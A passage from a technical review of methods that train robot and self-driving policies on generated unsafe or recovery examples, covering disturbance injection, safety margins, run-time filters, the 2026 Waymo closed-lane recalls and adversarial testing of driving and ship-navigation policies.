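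The generated crashes create a conflict, because the imitation loss rewards the network for following the same curve that the collision loss penalises. Bansal and colleagues tried two solutions. In one, they halved the weight of the imitation loss. In the other, which they call imitation dropout, they switched it off for a random half of the examples. They compared five networks in simulation, with 20 scenarios for each test.

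| Network | Passing a parked car | Recovering after starting off-centre |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Collides in about half of scenarios, sometimes gets stuck | Never |
| + generated paths | Collides in about half | 50% |
| + collision and other penalties | Collides in about half | 50% |
| + half weight on imitation | Collides in about half | 100% |
| + imitation dropout instead | Collides in 10% | 100% |

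The generated paths alone taught the network some recovery. Adding the penalties made little difference until the researchers reduced the influence of imitation, and for the parked car only dropout worked. Unsafe examples can therefore have almost no effect if another part of the training counteracts them. Behind a slow car, however, the network with half weight on imitation did best, while the dropout network twice tried to steer around the car and grazed the edge of the road.

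On 10,000 recorded examples, the network trained only to imitate predicted the human's path more accurately than the dropout network did, but it drove much worse, so a standard accuracy test would have ranked the two in the wrong order. Bansal and colleagues also used the dropout network to drive a real car, which handled stop signs and turns.

### Pushing the demonstrator towards danger

Fitting a curve back to the lane works for a car on a road, but the way back is harder to calculate for many other machines. Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-GIL*, instead have the demonstrator provide the recoveries. While a person or an expert program controls the robot, a computer adds a disturbance that pushes it towards danger:

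π_G(s) = π*(s) + d*(s).

Here π* is the expert's command, d* is the disturbance and π_G is the command that the robot carries out. At each step, d* is the push that would most quickly reduce the Hamilton-Jacobi value V, which falls as failure becomes harder to avoid. The computer limits the size of the push to a value picked at random between zero and a chosen maximum. The push imitates the worst mistake that the trained policy might make in that state.

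Suppose the expert commands a robot to turn left at 0.3 radians per second to avoid a pillar, but a disturbance adds 0.5 to the right. The robot turns right at 0.2 and gets closer to the pillar. At the next step, the expert commands a harder left turn, at 0.6. The dataset stores the expert's two commands without the disturbance. A policy cloned from this data learns to steer away from pillars when it is close to them, a situation that ordinary demonstrations would seldom include.

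In a simulated navigation task, the trained policy collided in 19% of runs when the maximum disturbance was 20% of the robot's turning range, and in 7% when it was 60%. The routes became slightly less efficient, with the average cost of a safe run rising by 6%. Random disturbances did not make the policy safer, since most random pushes don't lead towards an obstacle. DART, an existing method that matches its random noise to the policy's estimated errors, did not make it safer either.

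In a second simulation, a policy had to taxi an aircraft down a runway using only a camera. With a maximum disturbance of 10% or 30%, the trained policy left the runway in more than 60% of runs. At 50%, it did so in 11%. This task needed a much stronger disturbance than the 20% to 30% that Ciftci and colleagues suggest usually gives the best balance between safety and performance. Engineers will probably have to tune the strength for each machine, which means testing trained policies.

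Ciftci and colleagues also tested the method on a small real quadrotor that had to fly between cylinders. A human pilot gave a few demonstrations in two obstacle layouts, and each trained policy flew five times in each of four layouts. The policy cloned from ordinary demonstrations crashed in 11 of its 20 flights, and the one trained with SAFE-GIL never crashed. That difference is too large to be luck, but 20 flights are too few to show that crashes with SAFE-GIL are very rare. A policy that crashed 10% of the time would have about a one-in-eight chance of completing all 20.

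### Finding the worst push without equations

SAFE-GIL needs the machine's equations of motion, and the grids used to compute V can handle only a few state variables. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) introduces a successor, MPC-SafeGIL, that removes both restrictions and needs only a simulator.

Finding the worst push normally means solving a contest between a controller that tries to stay safe and a disturbance that tries to cause a crash. Qiu and colleagues simplify the contest for machines whose motion depends linearly on the command. If commands can be as large as ū and disturbances as large as d̄, the contest has the same outcome as a problem with no disturbance and commands limited to ū − d̄. The computer therefore simulates several hundred random command sequences within the smaller limit, combines the safest ones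 and takes their first command, w*. The disturbance is a push of size d̄ in the opposite direction:

d* = −d̄ if w* > 0, and d* = +d̄ if w* < 0.

If the safest move is to turn left, the disturbance pushes right.

Qiu and colleagues compared these pushes with those from the grid method on a simple steering problem. Over 100,000 states, the mean squared difference was 0.19. Every push was either +0.5 or −0.5, so the two methods must have pushed in opposite directions in about 19% of the states. The approximation was rough but good enough to improve the training data.

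A simulated four-legged robot learned to cross an unfamiliar course from demonstrations on randomly generated ones. Its policy received 92 numbers describing its surroundings and its body, far too many for a grid. After 80 demonstrations, it collided in about a quarter of runs. It collided less often than a cloned policy and reached its goal more often. In a racing simulator, the trained car covered an average of 68 metres of a new track before crashing or finishing, compared with 26 metres for the cloned policy and 43 to 49 for policies trained with random noise. Random noise had failed elsewhere but helped here, presumably because almost any push endangers a car at racing speed.

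The racing test also included DAgger, in which an expert labels the states that the policy reaches. DAgger did worse than plain cloning. The expert was a simple program that steered towards the nearest waypoint, and its labels were poor when the car was far from its usual line. A policy's own mistakes can reveal which states matter, but DAgger still needs an expert that can supply the right actions in those states.

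Qiu and colleagues then collected simulated demonstrations for a quadrotor that sensed its surroundings with eight distance readings. In simulation, the policy trained with disturbances flew safely in 73% of runs, compared with 41% for the cloned policy. On the real quadrotor, it completed 9 of 12 flights and the cloned policy completed 3. The cloned policy tended to back away from an obstacle correctly but then keep flying backwards, even when a gap opened in front of it. Its training data contained few examples of backward flight, so it had not learned to resume the task. A recovery example therefore needs to include the return to normal operation as well as the escape.

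### Making recoveries from demonstrations that already exist

SAFE-GIL and MPC-SafeGIL require new demonstrations. Two methods from 2026 use existing ones but mostly address dropped objects and missed grasps rather than injuries or crashes.

PGDG, which Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, can start from a single demonstration. In one task, a robot with two arms has to flip a cardboard box. The method works in a simulator as follows:

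1. Move the box to a new starting position and adapt the demonstrated movement to it.
2. Try many variations of the movement, and keep only those that succeed.
3. Favour runs that stray a moderate distance from the demonstration. A run that hardly deviates teaches nothing about recovery, and one that deviates further than most successful runs may have succeeded by luck.
4. Remove near-duplicates, and use the remaining runs to choose the next round of variations.
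5. After the last round, find the riskiest states and search for better actions there. Keep a new action only if the whole task still succeeds.

Dai and colleagues compared this with simply adapting the demonstration to new starting positions. Across four simulated tasks, the trained policies' success rates rose from 38–70% to 78–97%. On a real robot, success at flipping the box rose from 35% to 82% over 40 trials. The same data also helped GR00T, a large general-purpose robot model, which averaged 77% after training on it and 46% after training on the simpler data.

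PGDG discards failed runs, so the policy gets no explicit negative examples. PGDG's recoveries also stay close to the original demonstration. If the person demonstrated a fragile way of flipping the box, the policy will learn to recover within that approach and won't learn a sturdier one.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis*, generate failures and corrections together. Their system, Dream2Fix, changes the robot's actions in a successful recording around the moment the gripper closes. For example, the gripper may close late, close too weakly or approach a few steps too far to one side. A learned video model then generates video of what would have followed. Because Li and colleagues introduced the error, they know how to reverse it and can attach the correction to the video automatically.

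The video model often gets the physics wrong, so four automatic checks look for distorted images, impossible joint movements and supposed failures that actually succeed. The checks rejected 41.9% of the videos and left more than 120,000 pairs of failures and corrections. Li and colleagues used these pairs to train a vision-language model that watches a robot's attempt and proposes a correction.

On generated videos that the model hadn't seen, its corrections scored 81.3% for accuracy, compared with 19.7% for GPT-4o. On videos from a real robot, the score fell to 47.2%. When the model only had to judge whether a real attempt had succeeded, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 93% for the model that Li and colleagues had started from. Training on the generated failures seems to have taught the model how to correct errors but made it somewhat worse at recognising them in real footage.

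A real robot recovered from 46% of failures using corrections from Dream2Fix's model, compared with 36% using corrections from Gemini 3 Flash. With 50 runs for each model, that difference could easily be chance. Dream2Fix shows that engineers can generate recovery examples with few resources, but it provides little evidence about training a policy on them, because a separate model proposes the corrections and the robot's control policy stays unchanged.

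### How dangerous examples can make a policy worse

The most obvious risk is that the policy copies the unsafe action. An unsafe pair must therefore never enter a cloned policy's data as an ordinary demonstration. SAFE-GIL avoids this by storing the expert's command in place of the disturbed one. Bansal and colleagues gave their generated paths a tenth of the weight of real driving so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) also shifts a car's recorded state to create new examples, and keeps the shifted speed above zero so that the planner doesn't learn to reverse. When PROCO's developers put real unsafe recordings back into the training data, violations rose, and they suspected that the policy was copying the unsafe actions.

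A policy can also become too cautious, which doesn't show up in collision rates. Qiu and colleagues saw this with GAIL, which trains a policy to behave in ways that a second network can't distinguish from the expert's behavior. With fewer than 60 demonstrations, the GAIL robot collided about as rarely as the one trained with their method, but it reached the goal much less often because it tended to circle the obstacles. When Bansal and colleagues tested their networks behind a slow car, some stopped and never started again. Studies of safety training should therefore report how often the policy completes its task, as most of the studies discussed here do.

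Poorly chosen negatives do a different kind of damage, as with the crowd robot's 18.6% collision rate. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) warns about *false negatives*, which are good examples that a contrastive method treats as bad. A network that can't separate them from the real negatives learns to represent similar situations as different. Too large a danger zone can create false negatives. A 0.6-metre circle suits a robot moving among strangers, but would mark many couples walking side by side as collisions. Liu and colleagues used 0.2 metres to predict pedestrians' paths.

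Recovery examples can be badly chosen too. Both disturbance methods stop helping if the push is so strong that the expert can't save the robot. An infeasible state can still be used to train the policy to avoid the actions that lead to it, but it can't serve as a recovery example because no action from there can save the robot. When Dai and colleagues skipped the step that removes near-duplicates, larger datasets did not reliably produce better policies, because the extra runs mostly repeated a few easy recoveries.

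Collision data is also hard to combine with other training data. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) identifies three obstacles to training a driving system on collisions: the system relies too heavily on imitation, ordinary driving data is far more plentiful, and the two kinds of data come from different sources. ChauffeurNet's results illustrate the first obstacle, since its collision penalty did little until the researchers weakened the imitation loss.

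### Does the training make policies safer?

The fourth premise, that training on unsafe pairs makes a policy safer, holds only under three conditions. The policy must also learn a better action, from ordinary demonstrations, as in Social-NCE, or from recovery examples. The unsafe pairs must be truly dangerous and close to what the policy might otherwise do. The rest of the training must not reward the behaviour that these pairs are used to penalise.

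The evidence for recovery examples is stronger than the evidence for negatives alone because it includes tests on real quadrotors and robot arms, though only dozens of trials. The best result for negatives comes from a simulated crowd, and the gains on driving benchmarks are small. No experiment has trained the same policy with negatives only, recoveries only, and both. ChauffeurNet comes closest. Its generated recoveries helped by themselves, while its penalties helped only in combination with other changes.

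The improvement may shrink as datasets grow, since Social-NCE and SAFE-GIL both helped most when there were few demonstrations. But even with its large dataset, ChauffeurNet never recovered from an off-centre start until its training included generated paths.

These experiments do not show whether generating dangerous examples in advance is better than finding them by testing a policy and fine-tuning it from the states in which it failed. Most of the studies compared their methods with plain cloning or random noise, which are easier to beat.

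## When the model is wrong or the list of dangers is incomplete

The fifth premise is that generated pairs still help when the model is partly wrong and the list of dangers is incomplete. If engineers have modelled a known danger badly, they can compensate with extra caution, but extra caution about hitting walls doesn't protect against a danger nobody has listed.

### The same car on a wet road

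A dry-road model would be wrong on a wet road that halves the car's braking from 8 m/s² to 4 m/s². If the car is moving at 20 m/s, 45 metres from a stopped truck, it needs 25 metres to stop according to the model, so the state is labelled "safe" with 20 metres to spare. On the wet road it needs 50 metres, so it will hit the truck whatever it does.

| Gap when full braking starts | Dry road | Wet road |
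|---|---|---|
| 50 m | stops with 25 m to spare | stops just in time |
| 45 m | stops with 20 m to spare | hits the truck at 6 m/s |
| 25 m | stops just in time | hits the truck at 14 m/s |

A policy trained on the dry labels might coast until the gap is 25 metres, and on the wet road it would hit the truck at more than 30 mph. A finer grid or a larger network wouldn't help, because the calculation is already correct for a dry road.

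At 20 m/s, the dry model wrongly labels every gap between 25 and 50 metres as safe. It never labels a safe gap as unsafe, because a car that can't stop in time with good brakes can't do so with bad ones either. The unsafe examples generated for the dry road are therefore correct on the wet road, but there are too few of them. If the model had underestimated the brakes, some of the unsafe labels would be wrong instead, and the policy would learn to drive more slowly than it needs to.

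### A filter built for a simpler car

The racing study by Vamsi and colleagues includes a test of a mismatched model. The simulated car has tyres that can lose their grip, steering that takes time to turn and a motor that responds with a delay. One of the safety filters compared uses equations for a simpler vehicle with none of these complications, while another uses dynamics learned from the simulated car. A run counts as unsafe if the car hits something or leaves the track.

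| Speed | Filter | Unsafe runs (of 200) | Successful | Stalled | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s | None | 1 | 172 | 27 | 0 |
| 3.5 m/s | Simpler vehicle | 58 | 122 | 14 | 6 |
| 3.5 m/s | Learned dynamics | 0 | 166 | 34 | 0 |
| 4.0 m/s | None | 12 | 168 | 20 | 0 |
| 4.0 m/s | Simpler vehicle | 70 | 55 | 18 | 57 |
| 4.0 m/s | Learned dynamics | 0 | 169 | 31 | 0 |

With the filter designed for the simpler vehicle, 29% of runs were unsafe at the lower speed and 35% at the higher speed, far more than with no filter. Vamsi and colleagues explain that the filter's guarantee applies only to a car that obeys the simpler equations. Because a filter overrides the planner, a bad one replaces decisions that were mostly good.

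The wrong equations may not account for the whole difference. The two filters draw the boundary of the unsafe region differently, one with a formula and the other with a network trained on simulated emergency manoeuvres, and the study did not test a formula-based filter with the right equations. It also tested a filter rather than a policy trained on wrong labels, and such a policy might be less affected if it also learns from good demonstrations. So the result shows that a wrong model can do serious harm, but not how much of that harm would carry over into training.

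In a second experiment, closer to the wet road, Vamsi and colleagues lowered the friction of the simulated tyres and left the learned models unchanged. On 16 layouts at 4 m/s, a 15% loss of friction led to three unsafe runs for the planner alone and none with the learned filter. A 30% loss led to seven without the filter and one with it. The car also reached the goal more often with the filter, in 11 runs compared with 6 at the lowest friction.

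The filter probably tolerated some loss of friction because it kept some grip in reserve. It is designed to keep sideways acceleration below 80% of the modelled tyre limit. A 15% loss of friction leaves 85% of the modelled grip, which is enough for that, but a 30% loss leaves only 70%. With so few layouts, the difference at the lowest friction could still be due to chance (p = 0.07). The test may also be easier than driving on a wet road. The simulator's friction limit applies to the tyres' sideways forces, so the car may have braked almost as well as before.

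### What a safety margin costs

The simplest protection against a wrong model is to add a margin, labelling states unsafe somewhat earlier than the model requires. Suppose engineers add five metres to the car's dry stopping distance. At 20 m/s, the label changes to unsafe at 30 metres, which is enough on any road where the car can brake at 6.7 m/s² or more. A fixed margin gives less protection as speed rises. At 10 m/s, the same five metres would be enough for braking as weak as 4.4 m/s², but at 30 m/s the car would need to brake at 7.3 m/s² or more.

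Doubling the stopping distance would cover the wet road at every speed. But the car would then need a 50-metre gap at 20 m/s on dry roads too, where 25 metres is enough. If it had only 25 metres, it would have to slow to 14 m/s.

Vamsi and colleagues chose their margin by measuring errors. The network that scores states near an obstacle scored 1.70% of the held-out unsafe states as safe. When they raised the score required to count as safe from 0 to 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, these errors disappeared. The margin seems to have had little effect on performance. On the 12 layouts where the planner alone had been unsafe, the car reached the goal eight times with the margin and nine times without it, and no run was unsafe either way.

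However, this margin corrects only the network's mistakes in reproducing its labels, not errors in the learned dynamics that produced the labels. To choose a margin for the wet road, engineers need some evidence from wet roads.

The filter's caution is also harder to justify when there was little danger to begin with. At 3.5 m/s, the planner alone had one unsafe run in 200. With the learned filter, it had none, but the car completed six fewer runs and stalled seven more times. A passenger might accept that trade, but factory operators may be tempted to switch the filter off if their robot often stops.

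### Labels for the worst plausible model

Engineers can instead compute the labels for the worst model they consider plausible. In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac train a controller and an adversary against each other in simulation. The controller tries to keep the machine safe, while the adversary chooses disturbances that represent errors in the model. A third network learns the worst safety margin that will result when both play well. This is the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation with networks in place of a grid. The researchers keep the most successful controllers and adversaries and match them against each other, so that the final controller can beat more than its latest opponent.

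The labels then hold for any error within the adversary's range, which engineers have to choose. If the range includes braking as weak as 4 m/s², the car is safe on the wet road. If it also includes ice, where the car might brake at 1 m/s², the car could go no faster than 10 m/s with a clear gap of 50 metres, even on a dry road where 28 m/s would be safe.

A less restrictive solution for this error is to add the road's grip to the state and compute separate labels for dry, wet and icy roads. The car then slows down only when the road is slippery. But it needs a way to sense grip before it has to brake, and the extra variable makes the computation larger.

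### Treating the unknown as unsafe

A fixed margin stays the same however much the engineers learn. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method called Dyna-SAuR that starts out cautious and relaxes as data arrives. It needs a definition of failure and some initial recordings, and works as follows:

1. Train several networks to predict the next state. If their predictions for a state-action pair are too spread out, treat the pair as uncertain.
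2. Inside this learned model, train a safety filter to avoid both failures and uncertain pairs.
3. Train the control policy with the filter switched on, and record what happens.
4. Retrain the prediction networks on the larger dataset. More pairs become certain, so the next filter can permit more actions.

The filter earns one point for every step that stays within the safe and certain region. Leaving the region, through either a failure or an uncertain pair, ends the run with the same large penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total ranges from −100, for leaving at the next step, to 100, for never leaving. A predicted total of zero corresponds to leaving in about 69 steps. The filter also receives a small penalty for restricting the policy's choice of actions. Without it, the filter stayed safe but the policy performed worse.

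Eisele and colleagues tested the method on a cart that had to balance a pole while driving to a goal, and on a simulated two-legged walker whose state has 17 numbers. The method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the other methods, with at most one failure on the cart. These counts exclude any failures while collecting the initial recordings.

Dyna-SAuR earned less reward on both tasks than a method that also learned from a model but ignored safety. Its performance on the cart kept improving as the certain region grew towards the goal, but on the walker it levelled off, and the region appeared to expand less. Eisele and colleagues conclude that expanding the region efficiently is still a problem when the state has many variables. Some of the initial caution may therefore never go away on a complex machine.

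Dyna-SAuR wouldn't necessarily protect the car on the wet road either. If its networks had learned only from dry roads, they could all predict normal braking, as PROCO's could, and the method would treat that outcome as certain. The predictions would become more spread out only after the car had braked on some wet roads and the same action had produced different results.

### Known and unknown hazards

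All of these methods start from a danger that someone has already described. For dangers that nobody has described, carmakers have ISO 21448, a standard published in 2022. It covers "safety of the intended functionality", which means avoiding harm when no part is broken but the design can't handle the situation, such as when a camera mistakes a white lorry for the sky. A related standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor.

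ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For known hazardous scenarios, developers change the design or restrict where the car may drive, then test the car in those scenarios. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios with varied tests, including driving on real roads, and can treat any they find as known. The standard requires them to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but they don't have to prove that no unknown hazards remain.

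Analytic generation deals mainly with known dangers, but engineers who write the rule "do not hit anything" don't have to picture every crash. Although the method can't supply a missing rule, working backwards from an existing one can reveal infeasible states that nobody had thought of.

### Filling the list before deployment

Safety engineers try to complete the list through hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, March 2026) proposes a way to turn such an analysis into training data. Its example is a humanoid robot that helps in a kindergarten and has to put a can on a table.

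1. List everything worth protecting, without ranking or leaving anything out. Here that includes the children, the teachers, the robot and the furniture.
2. List how each of these could be exposed to harm. A falling object could hit a child, for instance.
3. Describe a chain of events that would cause the harm. The robot puts the can two centimetres from the table's edge, a child runs into the table and the can falls.
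4. Build a simulation of the room, and generate thousands of scenes with different tables, cans and lighting. A program labels each one.
5. Train the robot's models on the labelled scenes.

The kindergarten requires objects to be at least 10 centimetres from the edge, so a program can label each scene by measuring that distance. Apart from its use in training, the list could show a regulator which hazards the developers had considered.

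Odinokov and Yavorskiy report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that their procedure finds more hazards than other methods or produces safer robots. Their example doesn't show that the analysis helps find hazards either, since the 10-centimetre rule is in place before the first step. The rule also doesn't cover a danger included in the second step, that a child might suddenly reach out and collide with the robot. A can 11 centimetres from the edge counts as safe whether or not a child is beside it.

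Accident records are another place to find hazards. Odinokov and Yavorskiy describe ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind safety benchmark that draws on descriptions of real injuries from a US database. Such records include accidents that an engineer might not imagine, but they can't include accidents specific to machines that aren't yet in use.

Even a thorough list of single hazards leaves out many combinations. Thirty hazards can occur together in 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and each combination may call for a different response. Harm can also come from interactions between machines. Odinokov and Yavorskiy give the example of warehouse robots that each behave correctly but block one another. A list of state-action pairs for a single robot can't capture this danger, because it depends on what all the robots do.

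### A lane with nothing in it

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California, closed for construction. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the next day another Waymo tried to pass police cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer swerved in front of it. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city that had them. The company said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

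No braking equation describes the danger of driving in a closed lane. The lane may be empty for hundreds of metres, and a car in it can stop well before anything it can see. If the only constraint is to stay a metre away from obstacles, every action counts as safe until a worker or a machine appears. Cones and signs mark the lane as dangerous, but someone has to turn that into a constraint.

By November, however, closed lanes were already a known hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July, describes six cars that drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software on 3,871 vehicles and returned to the freeways over the summer. After the November incidents, California's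 regulator found that the earlier measures had not solved the problem.

According to the recall report, the cars entered the construction zones because they failed to recognise them, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause shows that a list of dangers also needs a ranking, because a car can swerve into a closed lane to avoid debris. Waymo's update ranked construction zones above other freeway hazards. That is probably right in most cases, but if a lorry has stopped directly ahead and the closed lane is empty, the car should take the closed lane. A yes-or-no label for each danger doesn't contain enough information to make that decision.

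A car can recognise a danger and still not respond safely. In another recall from 2026, Waymo cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) attributes the recalls to incidents involving closed freeway lanes and people directing traffic by hand. The cause-of-defect field in the July report is blank, so we can't tell from this case whether generated examples would have prevented the November incidents. The case does show that a company can know about a danger for months,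 change its software in response and still not remove the danger.

### Between the training points

Even an exact model and a complete list of dangers would not make a trained policy reliable everywhere, because training corrects a network only at particular points. Suppose a policy has learned to brake at 8 m/s² when the car is moving at 20 m/s and the gap is 30 or 31 metres. At 30.5 metres, a car braking at a constant rate needs at least about 6.6 m/s² to stop within the gap. The network might output only 5 m/s² there, and the training loss would still be zero.

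Engineers can rule this out if they know how quickly the network's output can change. If it changes by no more than 2 m/s² per metre, the braking at 30.5 metres is at least 7 m/s², which is enough. Such a guarantee requires a bound on this rate of change everywhere and training points that are close enough together. A few thousand points might be enough to cover the car's gap and speed, but the walker's state has 17 numbers, and ten values of each would make 10¹⁷ points. Without such a guarantee, a policy can break a limit that all its training data satisfied, as the robot arms did in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

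High average accuracy isn't a substitute for a margin. In the racing study, the network for obstacles put 99.7% of states on the correct side of the boundary. The car makes 50 decisions a second, so if the errors were scattered at random, one would occur about every seven seconds. They probably cluster near the boundary instead, which is why a margin works so well against them.

A policy trained with penalties may also trade safety for success at its task. Vamsi and colleagues compared their filter with SABLAS, an earlier method that penalizes violations of the limits during training, on a simple benchmark of 100 runs. SABLAS reached the goal in 89% of runs but kept its commands within the permitted range throughout only 53%. The filter's commands never left that range, because it treats the range as a fixed bound when it computes each command, but it reached the goal in only 71% of runs.

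### Checking each action as it comes

A run-time filter avoids the problem of gaps between training points because it checks the machine's current state. In Hsu and colleagues' version, a task policy proposes an action. The filter simulates taking that action for one step and then switching to a fallback policy designed only for safety. It computes all the states the machine could reach, given the assumed errors in the model. If none of them breaks a constraint, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

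Hsu and colleagues trained the fallback policy, but the filter doesn't depend on that training having succeeded, because it checks the fallback's path every time. They tested the filter on a simulated car with five state variables, few enough to compute the exact answer for comparison, and found no violations. Filters that needed less computation, using a learned safety score or simulating a single path, failed occasionally.

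The filter still depends on an accurate model and a complete list of constraints. On the wet road, a filter with a dry-road braking model would intervene too late. A filter that checks only for obstacles would let a car drive into an empty closed lane. Training on unsafe pairs computed from the same model and list would have both faults, and would also leave gaps between training points.

Vamsi and colleagues also put their filter on a policy that had learned to drive on an empty track and ignored obstacles. At 4 m/s, only one of its 200 runs was unsafe, compared with none for the planner that accounted for obstacles. But the policy stalled 44 times and the planner 31 times. The filter evidently provided most of the safety, and accounting for obstacles mainly helped the car finish, though the policy and planner differ in other ways and the test used a single simulated race track.

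The filter needed less than 8 milliseconds per step on one processor core, so computing time was not an obstacle. When a model is accurate enough to label unsafe pairs and fast enough to run on the machine, a filter seems the more direct way to prevent crashes. Training on unsafe pairs is more useful when the model is too slow to run on board, or when a filter alone would interrupt the machine too often.

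## Finding unsafe pairs by testing, and what each approach costs

Engineers have to test a particular policy to find out which dangers it will run into. They can search a simulator for situations in which it fails, train a second policy to make it fail, or prove mathematically where it can fail. All three methods produce counterexamples, specific states or runs in which the policy breaks a constraint. Engineers can then train the policy on these. According to the sixth premise, generating unsafe pairs beforehand takes fewer resources than testing.

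### A lead car that tries to cause a crash

*Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) tested two networks that try to keep a car two seconds behind the car in front, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Each had already driven for ten simulated hours behind a lead car that followed hand-written manoeuvres, including emergency ones, and neither had crashed. The imitation network looked safer, because its gap never fell below 1.7 seconds, while the reinforcement learning network's fell to 1.1.

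Kuutti and colleagues then replaced the script with an adversary, a reinforcement learner that controlled the lead car and earned more reward the closer the following car came. They limited the lead car's speed and acceleration to keep its driving plausible. Over more than 8,000 simulated hours, the adversary caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation network and 16 with the other network. All 16 came from settings that let the lead car go faster than it had during that network's training. The imitation network's flaw was that it sped up whenever the gap was longer than two seconds, even if the lead car was braking and the gap was closing fast.

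The adversary had far more driving time than the hand-written test, which partly explains the contrast. It needed 20 to 86 hours of driving on average to cause its first crash against the imitation network, depending on the speed limits, so a ten-hour adversarial test would probably have found no crashes either. In each training run, the adversary tended to settle on one way of causing crashes, so engineers need several runs to find several flaws.

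An engineer could have labelled accelerating towards a braking car as unsafe without any testing, since the danger follows from stopping distances, but the label would not have shown that the imitation network did this. Kuutti and colleagues' experiment shows how well an adversary finds failures. They did not retrain either network on the crashes, so it does not show how much a policy learns from them.

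Liu, Feng and their colleagues used a method called dense reinforcement learning to reduce the driving needed to test a car. *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), from Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle research centre, describes how a real car drove around a test track among virtual vehicles trained to create dangerous situations. The researchers trained those vehicles only on the rare dangerous moments in traffic data, such as a driver running a red light. Mcity says the method cuts test miles by 99.99%, which would reduce a road test from hundreds of millions of miles to tens of thousands. Feng expects the method to speed up training too, but the experiment did not measure that.

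### Keeping up with a policy that improves

A policy that learns from its failures may stop repeating them but start to fail in other situations. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which updates the adversary along with the driving policy. The adversary proposes several paths for another car and estimates how much reward the current policy would earn against each. It learns to favor paths with lower estimated rewards, while a penalty keeps those paths close to ordinary traffic. Because the adversary is trained to lower the whole reward, it also finds failures that aren't collisions, such as the policy's car stalling at a junction.

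The researchers trained policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms and tested them in five kinds of traffic.

| Traffic used in training | Average crash rate in tests |
|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 32.0% |
| Attacks from a heuristic | 28.7% |
| Attacks selected against the current policy, from a fixed generator | 25.8% |
| The same, with the generator also updated | 24.0% |

The heuristic attacks produced about 40% of the total improvement, and tailoring the attacks to the policy produced the rest. Crash rates varied by two to four percentage points between training runs, so the small differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain. Still, the pattern supports the rival view that a fixed set of dangers misses some of a policy's weaknesses, though it also suggests that a fixed set is worth having.

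### Searching for broken rules at sea

Engineers can also look for failures without training an adversary. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, trained a simulated ship to follow the traffic rules of the open sea. When two ships might collide, the rules say which of them must give way, and that ship has to change course clearly and in good time. Falsification means searching for a case in which a system breaks a stated rule. The method works like this:

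1. Choose random starting positions for two ships and a destination for the policy's ship.
2. Choose a series of commands for the other ship, simulate what happens and compute a score. The score is positive if the policy obeyed the rule and negative if it broke it, and its size shows by how much.
3. Change the other ship's commands to lower the score, and repeat until the policy breaks the rule or the search has used 320 simulations.
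4. Add the scenario to a pool of 1,024 on which the policy trains, and discard the oldest one.

The search first looks for situations where the ship encounters another ship, and only then for ways to make the policy fail, because a ship can't break the rules without an encounter. The other ship must obey the rules, so any failure is the policy's fault.

Müller and colleagues compared three search algorithms with a baseline policy trained on random scenarios. In random test encounters where a rule applied, the baseline obeyed it 78.3% of the time, while the policies trained using the search algorithms obeyed it 89 to 90% of the time. But those policies reached their destination in only 44 to 47% of runs, compared with 75% for the baseline.

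The new policies also got into more encounters. A rule applied in 33 to 38% of their runs, compared with 21% of the baseline's. Across all runs, the share with a violation fell only from 4.3% to between 3.4% and 3.7%, which seems a small gain given how much less often their ships arrived. The difference was larger in scenarios that the searches had generated, where the baseline obeyed the rules 36% of the time and the new policies at least 72%. But those scenarios came from the pools the new policies had trained on.

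The policies did not all use the same amount of computing. Each trained for 20 million steps, but that count excludes the simulations run during the searches, which could number 5,120 per training round. The baseline had an advantage too, because Müller and colleagues tuned the learning settings for it and reused them for the others.

They expect the search to become worthwhile as failures become rarer, because each search takes about the same number of simulations while random sampling needs more and more. With a limit of 320 simulations, a successful search takes fewer simulations than random sampling once fewer than about one random scenario in 320 exposes a failure. However, the search will presumably find nothing more often as the policy improves, which would raise the number of simulations needed per failure found.

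### Proving where a policy fails

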